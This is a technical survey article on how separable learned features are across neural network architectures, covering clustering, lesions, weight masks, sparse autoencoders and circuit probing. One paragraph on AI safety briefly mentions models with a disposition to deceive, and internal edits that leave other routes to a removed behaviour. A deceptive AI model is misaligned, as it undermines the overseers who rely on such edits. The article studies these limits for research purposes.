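# Feature modularity and intervention efficacy across neural network architectures

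## Features, modules, interventions and the architectures compared

Feature modularity is the degree to which the parts of a trained neural network that carry one learned property of its input can be separated from the parts that carry other properties. Intervention efficacy is the degree to which a deliberate change to those parts alters the intended behaviour reliably, by a useful amount and without impairing other behaviour. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of trained networks, have measured both in image classifiers, language models and small recurrent networks trained on laboratory tasks. Their results differ considerably between kinds of network, but it is often unclear how much of the difference comes from the architecture (how the designer chose to connect the network's components) and how much from the training data, model size, task or measurement method.

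Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, trained AlexNet, an image classifier, to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place. One unit in the fifth convolutional layer came to respond to beds, although the labels named only places. Silencing that unit made the network much worse at recognising bedrooms and youth hostels but hardly changed its overall accuracy. This does not establish that silencing the unit removes the network's ability to recognise beds and leaves its other abilities intact, because other units may still respond to beds and the silenced unit may also have responded to other things.

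There are three separate questions. The first is whether the network represents beds at all, meaning that some readout of its internal activity can tell a photograph with a bed from one without. The second is whether that representation is separable from the ones for lamps and wardrobes. The third is whether editing the bed representation changes the network's behavior.

A property can be easy to read out of a network and matter little to its output. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) discusses a neuron in a recurrent network that an earlier team had trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The neuron's activation matched the best methods of its day at predicting whether a review was favourable. A later study questioned the neuron's role in the network's own predictions, but the results were unclear. Researchers therefore try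 to follow a probe (a simple classifier trained on a network's activations) with an intervention. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades claims about features on a six-level scale. Successful decoding falls in the lowest two levels, and showing that an edit changes behaviour through the claimed pathway is the fifth.

This matters for AI safety because the target of an edit may be knowledge of how to make a weapon, or a disposition to deceive. An edit that removes the behaviour on the test prompts but leaves another route to it gives false assurance, and few developers would ship an edit that also ruins ordinary chemistry answers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that even a causally confirmed mechanism does not automatically give reliable control. Other components may compensate for the disabled one,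 and an edit that works in one model may fail in another.

### Units, directions and features

A layer's activations on one input form a list of numbers, $h$. A unit is one coordinate of $h$, either a neuron or, in a convolutional network, a channel. A direction is a vector $w$ of length one, and the dot product $w \cdot h$ measures how far the activations extend along it. A unit is the special case where $w$ has a one in one place and zeros elsewhere. Several directions together span a subspace.

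Most work on interventions assumes that features lie along directions. If feature $i$ has strength $f_i$ on some input and direction $w_i$, the activations are

$$h = \sum_i f_i\, w_i .$$

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation of this form linear. The features can be complicated functions of the input, but the map from feature strengths to activations must be linear. They tentatively defined features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and conceded that this is slightly circular. They had considered "any function of the input", which would include a mixture of cat and car, and "any property that people understand", which would exclude properties that networks use but people do not yet understand. Intervention experiments mostly define a feature more loosely, as a property of the input or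 of the computation that the network represents internally.

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated features. Barez and colleagues add a causal condition, that changing the unit's activation must affect behaviour tied to each of them. It is tempting to conclude from a layer full of such units that the network's functions are hopelessly entangled, and a two-dimensional example shows why that does not follow. Let $f_1$ be the strength of "bed" and $f_2$ the strength of "snow", and begin with a layer of two units that carry one each. Now rotate the layer by 45°, as Shi and colleagues do to make the same point:

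$$n_1 = \frac{f_1 - f_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad n_2 = \frac{f_1 + f_2}{\sqrt{2}} .$$

Both units now respond to both features. The bed direction has become $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and the snow direction $(-1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, still at right angles. For a photograph with a bed and no snow ($f_1 = 1$, $f_2 = 0$), ablating the first unit by setting $n_1$ to zero lowers the reading along the bed direction from one to one half and raises the reading along the snow direction from zero to one half. Subtracting the component along the bed direction from the same activations instead reduces the bed reading to exactly zero and leaves the snow reading at $f_2$, whatever the value of $f_2$.

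The same holds in a thousand dimensions, where a dense rotation can spread two functions over every neuron while keeping them perfectly separable. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, use this fact to define three nested levels of modularity. A network may be modular in its units, only after a rotation, or only after a more general invertible map that allows the subspaces to be non-orthogonal. At each level they look for a double dissociation, in which either function can be removed without impairing the other.

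Superposition stores more features than a layer has dimensions by using overlapping directions, and no rotation can undo it. In the smallest case, again from Shi and colleagues, two features share one unit, $h = f_1 - f_2$. A ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, can recover the features as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ unless both are present at once. If each occurs independently on one input in a hundred, both are present on one input in ten thousand. A purely linear readout does much worse, never explaining more than half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are. Sharing a unit lets the network store both features with few errors, but it makes them hard to edit separately, because pushing $f_1$ up along this axis pushes $f_2$ down and zeroing the unit erases both.

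Adding dimensions reduces the conflict but doesn't eliminate it. For $d$ unit vectors in $m$ dimensions, the squared overlaps between different vectors add up to at least $d(d-m)/m$. In a 2,560-dimensional layer that holds a very large number of features, the root-mean-square overlap between two features is therefore at least about 0.02. That is negligible for any one pair, but it may matter more when an edit pushes hard along one direction and slightly changes the values along thousands of others.

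In the toy examples the directions are known beforehand. In a trained network someone has to find them, and the usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a trained dictionary that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions. In the notation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), with $x$ for the layer's activation vector, the encoder and decoder are

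$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinearity such as the ReLU. Training rewards a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ and penalises using many entries of $f(x)$ at once. Each entry is the strength of one candidate feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. An experimenter can then raise or lower one entry and carry the resulting change in $\hat{x}$ back into the network. "Candidate" deserves some weight here. Shi and colleagues report an experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

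### Where one can intervene

A convolutional network slides learned filters across an image. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, write $a_u(x, p)$ for the output of filter $u$ on image $x$ at position $p$, so a channel is a map of responses rather than a single number. To remove a channel, they set its map to zero everywhere, without retraining or otherwise changing the network. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the classifier they studied, has 512 channels, each an obvious candidate for removal. One can also change a channel at only some positions, as they did in an image generator to add a door at a chosen spot.

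A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image. For each token it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, to which every block adds its output. Attention heads bring in information from other tokens. An MLP, a small two-layer network, then works on each token by itself. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives the MLP's step as, in simplified notation,

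$$x \leftarrow x + g(x\, W_{\text{in}})\, W_{\text{out}},$$

where $g$ acts on each number separately and the numbers that come out of $g$ are the MLP neurons. An experimenter can therefore change an MLP neuron, the output of an attention head, or a direction in the residual stream.

These sites need not divide up the work in the same way. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* describes transformers trained on sequences with several independent hidden factors. The factors sat in orthogonal subspaces of the residual stream, but the attention circuits that updated them were not necessarily divided by factor. Removing a head could therefore disturb several factors, unlike removing a subspace, which would disturb only one.

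A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time and carries a state from each step to the next. State-space models such as Mamba are recurrent language models of this type. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, write the update in one block as

$$s_t = A_t\, s_{t-1} + B_t\, x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t\, s_t + D_t\, x_t,$$

with $s_t$ for the recurrent state after token $t$, $x_t$ for the block's input and $y_t$ for its output. Mamba has a residual stream as well, so there are two places to intervene. The stream holds a vector for the current token, while the state is a compressed record of everything so far. An edit to $s_t$ passes through $A_{t+1}$ into the next state, and so on down the sequence until it fades.

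A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP in a block with many MLPs, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to a few of them. Interventions can target the router's choice, a whole expert, or neurons inside an expert. Nemotron 3.5, a hybrid that Wang and Reid use as a control, combines Mamba-2 layers, attention and experts, and uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token.

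### Why some axes are special

Editing single units makes sense only if the coordinate axes mean something. A pointwise nonlinearity, which acts on each coordinate separately, can give them meaning. For example, a ReLU leaves the vector $(0, 1)$ unchanged. But if the vector is first rotated by 45°, to roughly $(-0.71, 0.71)$, the ReLU sets the negative entry to zero, and rotating back gives $(0.5, 0.5)$. Rotating a layer's activations before the nonlinearity therefore changes what the layer computes, so the choice of axes matters. Elhage and colleagues call such a set of axes a privileged basis. It encourages features to align with units but does not force them to, and superposition works against this alignment.

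Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, formalize the incentive as a theorem. If two networks' activations match up to a linear map and a shift, both before and after a layer's nonlinearity, and the task exercises every unit in that layer, then the units themselves must match one for one, up to rescaling. The proof for ReLUs relies on the kink that each unit puts into the layer's output where its input crosses zero. A linear map cannot remove a kink, so the two networks' kinks must coincide. The result covers the attention and MLP branches of a transformer but not the residual stream.

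No pointwise nonlinearity acts on a transformer's residual stream. The blocks read from it and write to it through matrices, so rotating the whole stream and building the opposite rotation into those matrices changes the coordinates but not the outputs. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, did this to a trained language model with 200 million parameters, and its test loss barely changed. They first had to replace the standard layer normalisation, which depends slightly on the axes, with a version that does not.

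Yet the coordinates of their ordinary trained model were clearly not arbitrary. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values, which would have been spread across many coordinates if the axes had been chosen at random. The change of normalisation did not remove these extremes, and further experiments made rounding error an unlikely cause. They tentatively attributed the effect to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the update of each weight separately and so gives the stored coordinates a special role. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, supports this explanation with a 12-million-parameter language model that developed no preferred axes when trained with plain gradient descent.

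These accidental axes match across models only slightly better than randomly rotated ones. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared the residual streams of 12 language models, three of them Mamba models, by pairing each coordinate in one model with its best-correlated coordinate in another. The average correlation was 0.27 with the native axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap was tiny but appeared in every pair of models. The best rotation they found did far better than either. In a separate comparison of Pythia models at successive points in training, the advantage of the native axes rose from about 0.003 at random initialisation to 0.014 at the end, so most of it comes from training rather than architecture. Editing a single residual coordinate is therefore slightly more likely than editing a random direction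 to affect something the model shares with other models.

In convolutional networks for vision, the native axes come much closer to the best rotation, according to earlier work that de Varda and colleagues cite. Many of these networks apply a nonlinearity to the residual stream itself, but this may not explain the difference. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) reports that trained copies of ResNet-20, a small convolutional network with a residual stream, agreed on their axes about as well without the nonlinearity after each addition. The vision networks also learned from images and the others from text. De Varda and colleagues leave open whether the gap comes from the models or from language, where one hidden state has to hold grammar, word meaning and discourse at once.

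## Measuring modularity from weights and single units

Where features line up at least partly with neurons or channels, researchers can look for modules by grouping those units. Grouping them by their connections measures structural modularity, meaning dense wiring within groups and sparse wiring between them. Removing a group and checking what the network loses comes closer to measuring functional modularity, the separability of functions under intervention. Researchers developed the main procedures in 2020 and 2021 on networks that are small by today's standards, and later work has mostly narrowed what one can conclude from them.

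### Clustering the wiring

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, turned trained image classifiers into graphs. Each neuron becomes a node, and the edge between two neurons in adjacent layers has the absolute value of the weight that connects them. In a convolutional network the nodes are channels, and an edge is the sum of the absolute values in the slice of filter that links two channels. A node's degree is the total weight of its edges, and a group's volume, $\text{vol}(X)$, is the sum of its members' degrees. With $W(X, \bar X)$ for the weight of the edges that leave group $X$, the normalised cut of a division into $k$ groups is

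$$\text{n-cut}(X_1, \dots, X_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar X_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)} .$$

In a graph of four neurons with edge weights a–b = 1, c–d = 1 and b–c = 0.1, the natural split, {a, b} and {c, d}, cuts only the weak edge. Each group has volume 2.1, so the n-cut is 0.1/2.1 + 0.1/2.1 ≈ 0.095. The split {a, c} and {b, d} cuts every edge and scores 2.1/2.1 + 2.1/2.1 = 2. The n-cut divided by the number of groups, $k$, is the probability that an edge leads out of its group, if we pick a group uniformly at random and then pick one of its edge ends in proportion to weight. This probability is about 5% for the natural split and 100% for the other.

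Finding the best division of a large graph is intractable, so Filan and colleagues approximated it with spectral clustering. With the edge weights in a matrix $A$ and the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix $D$, the method computes the eigenvectors of $D^{-1}(D - A)$ with the smallest eigenvalues. For the four neurons, the smallest eigenvalue is 0, and its eigenvector is constant, so it does not separate them. The next eigenvalue is 1/11, with eigenvector (1, 0.91, −0.91, −1), which puts a and b on one side and c and d on the other. In a larger graph, $k$ eigenvectors give each neuron $k$ coordinates, and k-means, a standard algorithm for grouping nearby points, forms the clusters. The eigenvalues here are 0, 0.09, 1.91 and 2, and the large gap after the second suggests two clusters. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) uses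 the largest gap to count the modules in trained networks.

Any uneven set of weights will cluster to some extent. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the shuffled network. They repeated this 50 times, or 100 times for models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The results below use 12 clusters. MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small photographs. Pruning here removes 90% of the weights, and dropout turns off random neurons during training.

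| Network | Training data | n-cut, trained | n-cut, shuffled (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, pruned | MNIST | 8.88 | 9.18 |
| MLP, dropout, pruned | MNIST | 8.35 | 9.25 |
| Small CNN, pruned | MNIST | 10.46 | 10.03 |
| VGG, pruned | CIFAR-10 | 8.13 | 3.60 |
| VGG, dropout, pruned | CIFAR-10 | 6.34 | 7.98 |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 7.80 | 8.21 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 4.13 | 4.19 |
| Inception-V3 | ImageNet | 2.91 | 2.94 |

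Both kinds of MLP had a lower n-cut than all 50 shuffles in each of five training runs. But an n-cut of 8.88 over 12 clusters means an edge leads out of its cluster 74% of the time, compared with about 86% in an untrained network. An earlier version of the paper, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), called its networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

The shuffled copies of the ImageNet models rank in the same order as the trained models and have nearly the same n-cuts, so the differences between architectures mostly do not come from the learned arrangement of weights. Shuffling destroys only that arrangement and preserves which layers connect and how strong each layer's weights are. Inception's low n-cut probably reflects the parallel branches that its designers built in, as Filan and colleagues suggest, and the learned arrangement lowers it by only 0.03.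 Each trained ImageNet model has a lower n-cut than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled copies, so the effect of learning is reliable, but it is very small in ResNet-50 and Inception.

How a network is trained can matter more than its architecture. The pruned VGG was far less clusterable than its shuffles when trained without dropout, but clearly more clusterable than them when trained with it. Pruned MLPs trained with an L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero, scored 10.06, while their shuffles averaged 2.72.

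Clustering seems to come from learning rather than from gradient descent alone. MLPs that failed to learn 60,000 random images with random labels were no more clusterable than their shuffles, but all ten that memorised 3,000 such images without dropout were. The evidence that clusters correspond to separate jobs is mixed. When pruned MLPs had to add two digits shown side by side, modulo 10, they were more clusterable than their shuffles by 0.72, compared with 0.11 when both halves showed the same digit and the network only had to name it. But combining digit recognition with an unrelated line-counting task gave an n-cut between those of the two separate tasks. Filan and colleagues had expected it to be lower than both if different regions specialised in different kinds of input.

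The usual alternative to n-cut is the modularity score $Q$, from Newman and Girvan's *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*:

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m} \sum_{i,j} \left( A_{ij} - \frac{d_i d_j}{2m} \right) \delta(c_i, c_j),$$

where $m$ is the total edge weight, $d_i$ the degree of node $i$, and $\delta(c_i, c_j)$ is one if $i$ and $j$ share a group and zero otherwise. The subtracted term is the weight one would expect between $i$ and $j$ if the edges were random but the degrees stayed the same. In the four-neuron graph the natural split scores 4/4.2 − 0.5 ≈ 0.45 and the other −0.5. When the $k$ groups have equal volume, $Q = 1 - 1/k - \text{n-cut}/k$, so for a fixed $k$ the two scores rank such divisions identically. $Q$ can also help to choose $k$, since one can look for the number of groups at which it peaks.

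Real-world networks with strong communities typically have $Q$ between 0.3 and 0.7. But according to *Quality functions in community detection* (2007), the maximum $Q$ usually grows with the size of the graph, and random graphs can score high too. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) divides a graph of communication channels between attention heads in GPT-2, an early language model, into five communities and reports $Q = 0.283$. Ten runs of the clustering algorithm produced similar groupings, with $Q$ between 0.264 and 0.285, so the division is fairly stable. Whether 0.283 is high depends on how high $Q$ gets in random graphs of that size.

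A graph score can be computed without observing the network's behaviour. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's bias and incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten changes the graph but not the network's outputs. Taking absolute values of the weights also treats excitation and inhibition alike, although *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) uses a signed version of $Q$ that scores them separately. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) instead computes $Q$ from the similarity between units, which takes their behaviour into account but still requires no intervention.

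Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested directly whether modular wiring produces modular function. They connected two recurrent groups of 100 neurons and gave each group its own handwritten digit. The network had to report one digit or the other depending on whether the two had the same parity, so each group needed only one bit from the other. The modularity of the wiring is $Q = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)/(1+p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of possible connections between the groups that exist, and its maximum is 0.5. They measured specialisation by retraining a small readout, by learning weight masks and by correlating each group's activity with each digit. At $Q = 0.35$, where about 18% of the cross-connections exist, the groups had specialised little or not at all. The readout and correlation measures began to rise only above $Q = 0.49$, where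 fewer than 1% of the cross-connections exist.

One possible reason is that $Q$ counts direct connections, while a recurrent network can pass a signal over several steps. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) argues that modular wiring gives modular function only if these longer paths also follow the module boundaries. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, later tested several variants of the architecture and found that specialisation also required separable features in the environment and emerged mainly when the network's resources were tight.

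### Lesioning the clusters

A cluster is a useful target for intervention only if removing it has an effect that removing any similar group would not. Hod, Filan and colleagues tested this in image classifiers in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021). They clustered each network's neurons by the network's weights or by the correlations between the neurons' activations, then split each cluster by layer. They lesioned each piece by zeroing all weights into and out of its neurons, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drops from lesioning 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer.

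Each piece gets a percentile $p$ among its random groups, and a low $p$ means it did more damage than most of them. Hod and colleagues averaged $-\log p$ over all pieces, which gives about 0.98 if the clusters are no different from random groups. They also computed an effect measure, the average of $2x/(x+\mu)$, where $x$ is the damage from the piece and $\mu$ is the mean damage from its random groups. A value of 1 means no difference. The two measures can lead to different conclusions. For example, if half the pieces do more damage than all 19 of their random groups and half do less than all of them, the percentiles are 0.025 and 0.975. The average of $-\log p$ is then 1.86, well above 0.98, even though the average percentile is 0.5, as it would be for random groups.

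In several networks, clustering the weights of the whole network found some very important groups, even though the average cluster mattered less than a random one. A VGG on CIFAR-10 scored 1.50 with an effect measure of only 0.68, ResNet-18 scored 1.42 with 0.93, and a small CNN scored 1.29 with 0.84. In two other networks, clusters were important unusually often and also mattered more than random groups on average. VGG-16 on ImageNet scored 2.54 with an effect measure of 1.21, and an MLP on MNIST scored 2.13 with 1.12. Architecture alone cannot explain the split, since VGG networks fall on both sides. The two VGGs also differed in data and training.

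A group of neurons can be important without being specialised. Hod and colleagues measured specialisation as the difference between a lesion's effects on the most and least affected classes. In every network they lesioned, this difference was smaller on average for clusters than for random groups. In VGG-16, however, clusters responded more strongly than random groups to images synthesised to excite all their neurons at once. The neurons in a cluster apparently respond to a common visual pattern that no single class depends on.

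A unit's strong response to one pattern is evidence of selectivity but, like a successful probe, does not by itself show that the unit affects the output. Researchers dispute how well selectivity predicts the damage from ablation in convolutional networks. Hod and colleagues offer their procedure as a way to screen for groups that deserve closer study. It works only on whole neurons, so it can miss functions that, as Saha and colleagues argue, separate only after a rotation.

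### Learning a mask for one function

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, chose a function and searched for the weights it needs. They studied weights rather than neurons because two functions can pass through the same neuron along different weights, with the neuron only passing signals along.

They first train a network normally and freeze it. Each weight $w_i$ then gets a trainable number $l_i$, and $\sigma(l_i)$, which lies between zero and one, is the probability of keeping that weight. It starts at 0.9. At each step they sample a mask $b$ of zeros and ones, run the masked network on one subtask only, and adjust the $l_i$ to reduce

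$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{subtask}}(w \odot b) + \alpha \sum_i l_i, \qquad b_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(\sigma(l_i)),$$

where $w \odot b$ is the weights with the mask applied. The second term pushes out weights that the subtask can do without. Sampling a zero or a one has no useful gradient, so they use the gradient of a smooth approximation instead. At the end they keep the weights with $\sigma(l_i) > 0.5$. A mask with intermediate values could rescale the weights and so build a function that the network had never learned, which is why they insist on zeros and ones.

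In their terms, a network *specialises* if it uses different weights for very different functions, and *reuses* if it uses the same weights wherever it needs the same function. Their main test inverts the mask, which removes the weights chosen for one function and shows which functions the network can still perform. To test specialisation, they trained networks to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100, with the same inputs and outputs for both operations. To test reuse, they trained networks to compute two sums, $a+b$ and $c+d$, with separate inputs and outputs for each. An LSTM is a recurrent network with learned gates that control what it remembers.

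| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on that function | Accuracy on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Addition | 13% | 69% |
| Feedforward | Multiplication | 17% | 20% |
| LSTM | Addition | 2% | 6% |
| LSTM | Multiplication | 2% | 1% |
| Feedforward | First sum | 20% | 94% |
| LSTM | First sum | 2% | 100% |

Csordás and colleagues concluded that typical networks specialise but do not reuse. The claim about reuse is well supported, since both networks learned addition twice, in nearly independent sets of weights. The method can detect sharing, because the masks overlapped almost perfectly when the researchers copied the input and output weights of one sum to the other, making the two sums indistinguishable to the hidden layers. The claim about specialisation is weaker. The masks for addition and multiplication did differ, particularly in the hidden layers, but removing either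 from the LSTM ruined both operations, so this was not a double dissociation. Two copies of one function separated cleanly when their inputs and outputs differed, while two different functions with common inputs and outputs stayed entangled. Csordás and colleagues themselves attribute sharing mostly to the location of inputs and outputs.

They found little reuse in other architectures either. They trained LSTMs and transformers on SCAN, a dataset of commands such as "jump twice" that the network must translate into actions. Once the networks had been trained on all kinds of commands, they learned masks on restricted subsets. These masks removed weights needed for other combinations of the same words, and accuracy on those combinations fell. A transformer trained on school mathematics likewise lost accuracy on hard problems when the mask was learned on easy problems of the same type.

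In CNNs trained on CIFAR-10, they learned one mask for each class, leaving that class out of the mask's training data. The missing class lost 40 to 60% of its accuracy in a simple CNN and almost 100% in ResNet-110, while other classes changed little. When "airplane" was left out, the network labelled aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds. ResNet-110 looks more modular, but it also had a different training procedure and a weaker mask penalty. In the simple CNN, dropout alone made the missing class's drop in accuracy roughly 30 to 40% larger.

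### What a successful mask proves

A mask may pick out a subnetwork that the full network does not use. Earlier researchers had found masks that made even random, untrained networks perform well above chance. Csordás and colleagues checked for this by masking only the early or only the late layers. They reasoned that if the masked half still worked with the unmasked half, the masked half was probably doing its original job. Most networks lost little accuracy, but a large feedforward network on the double-addition task lost more, perhaps because it combined several redundant pathways. When the researchers removed the hidden-layer weights for one sum but left the input and output layers unmasked, the networks still got about 90% on both sums.

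Later methods try to rule out such spare routes. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) requires the rest of the network to perform poorly on the task once the chosen part is removed, a condition called completeness. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) describes the training loss, which pushes the rest of the network towards uniform guessing. The double-addition networks would fail this test because their remaining hidden weights still solved the task.

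More than one mask may pass the same test. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines strong non-uniqueness as two circuits (subgraphs of the network) each preserving performance on a task while sharing few connections. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits from several search methods with a reference circuit of the same size. On a task where a language model must complete a sentence with a larger number, one mask-learning method produced 30 distinct circuits with an average accuracy of 99.8%, compared with 99.7% for the reference. At most one of the 30 can be the reference circuit, and accuracy does not show which.

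The score also depends on how the experimenter ablates the rest of the network. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that measures of how well a circuit reproduces the full model are highly sensitive to apparently minor choices in the ablation. Masks from two architectures are therefore comparable only if the experimenter ablated both networks in the same way.

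### Circuit probing and shared intermediate variables

A mask could also pass the completeness test by removing something that every task needs. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) addressed this in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* by looking for single steps of a computation. They learned a mask over the neurons of one attention or MLP block so that the block's outputs were similar when a chosen variable had the same value and dissimilar when it had different values. They then tested this grouping on new inputs, using a classifier that had seen one example of each value. Finally, they ablated the circuit the mask had selected and measured the model's behaviour.

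They trained a transformer on two tasks. The first depended on $a$ modulo 29 and $b$ modulo 31, and the second on $a$ modulo 29 and $c$ modulo 23. Ablating the circuit for the shared remainder left accuracy below 4% on both tasks. Ablating the circuit for $b$ left accuracy at 3% on the first task and 28% on the second, while ablating the one for $c$ left it at 48% on the first and 5% on the second. The effects of ablating the $b$ and $c$ circuits form a double dissociation in direction, though a messy one. Erasing all linearly readable information about any of these variables from the residual stream reduced accuracy to below 5% on both tasks, so that method showed no separation between them.

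The transformer reused its computation of $a$ modulo 29, unlike the networks that learned addition twice. But the two tasks had the same input position for $a$ and the same output position for the answer, and Csordás and colleagues would also expect sharing in that case, so the result is weak evidence that transformers reuse more than other architectures.

Circuit probing distinguished variables that the network computed from ones that were merely decodable. In a transformer trained to compute $a^2 + b$ modulo 113, a linear probe recovered $b^2$ perfectly, although the task doesn't require it, while circuit probing reached 54.9% accuracy, with chance at 50%. Ablating the $b^2$ circuit still destroyed the model's performance, so a performance drop after ablation is little evidence that the network computes a variable unless the circuit has first passed the classification test.

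In GPT-2 Small, ablating a circuit in the sixth layer's attention block made the model much worse at matching verbs to singular and plural subjects, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". Ablating five random sets of the same number of neurons from outside the circuit did not. In the larger GPT-2 Medium, Lepori and colleagues found a comparable circuit for reflexive pronouns such as "themselves" but none for subject–verb agreement. They caution that failing to find a circuit does not prove that the model lacks the computation.

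## Finding modules that do not line up with neurons

A network can have separable functions without separable groups of neurons. This is clearest in small recurrent networks. An earlier team trained 256 of them on 20 tasks from animal experiments, such as remembering the direction of a stimulus or reporting the stronger of two stimuli. They grouped the neurons by how much each one's activity varied within each task. In their example network, silencing one group impaired the tasks that require a response opposite to the stimulus, while silencing other groups impaired other families of tasks.

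The number of groups depended mostly on the activation function, which turns a neuron's summed input into its output. Most networks with a ReLU or its smooth version, softplus, $\ln(1+e^x)$, had more than five groups. About 80% of those with a tanh, whose output runs from −1 to 1, or a rectified tanh had only two, the fewest the clustering algorithm allowed. No plain recurrent network with a tanh learned all 20 tasks, so all the tanh networks in the comparison had learned gates, which could explain part of the difference. But gating made little difference among the softplus and ReLU networks.

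The tanh networks may still have had modules. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained networks on 15 similar tasks and measured each neuron's variance separately in the stimulus, memory and response periods. Periods that needed similar computations had similar activity in tanh networks too, but the clusters were "not aligned to unit axes".

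### Why the activation function matters

Suppose a network keeps two tasks from interfering by making their activity vectors orthogonal. If no neuron's activity can be negative, no term in the dot product can be negative either, so the dot product is zero only if every term is zero. This means no neuron can be active in both tasks. With tanh, activity can be negative, so the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal even though both neurons are fully active in both tasks. Driscoll and colleagues give essentially this explanation and add that their networks were also penalized for high activity.

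*Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) argues that non-negativity makes single neurons selective for single factors. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) derives exactly when this happens in an optimal linear autoencoder with non-negative, low-energy activity. Suppose two features, $x$ and $y$, average zero and range from −1 to 1. If one neuron carries each, both need a baseline of 1 to stay non-negative, and the squared baselines add up to 2. If the neurons carry $(x+y)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(x-y)/\sqrt{2}$, each needs a baseline of $\sqrt{2}$, and the total is 4. The rest of the energy is the same either way, so separate neurons use less. But if $x$ and $y$ are never large together, so that $|x|+|y| \le 1$, the mixed neurons need baselines of only $1/\sqrt{2}$. Their total falls to 1, so mixing uses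 less energy. The training data can therefore determine whether a feature gets its own neuron, even when the architecture is fixed.

Non-negativity can't be the whole explanation, since the rectified tanh is non-negative and mostly produced two groups. The earlier team instead stressed saturation, the leveling off of both tanh and rectified tanh for large inputs. Yet *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* reports that networks with a sigmoid, which is non-negative and also levels off, resembled ReLU networks more than tanh networks on two other tasks. The resemblance was in the paths the whole population's activity took, which is not quite the same as having groups of neurons.

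### Three kinds of map

To look for modules at any orientation, Saha and colleagues multiply a layer's activation vector $h$ by a trained square matrix $Q$ and cut the result into three blocks:

$$z = Qh = [\,z_A,\; z_B,\; z_{\text{res}}\,].$$

The block $z_A$ should carry function A, $z_B$ function B, and $z_{\text{res}}$ everything else. Any layer holds more than two functions, so without the residual block, the method would mix unrelated information into both $z_A$ and $z_B$.

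Their three levels of modularity differ only in which matrices $Q$ may be. At the unit level, $Q$ is a permutation, which reorders the neurons without mixing them. At the orthogonal level, it may be any orthogonal matrix, which is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. At the linear level, it may be any invertible matrix with a bounded condition number, the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest. The levels are nested because every permutation is orthogonal and every orthogonal matrix is invertible with condition number 1. The strictest level that works describes how the two functions are arranged in the network.

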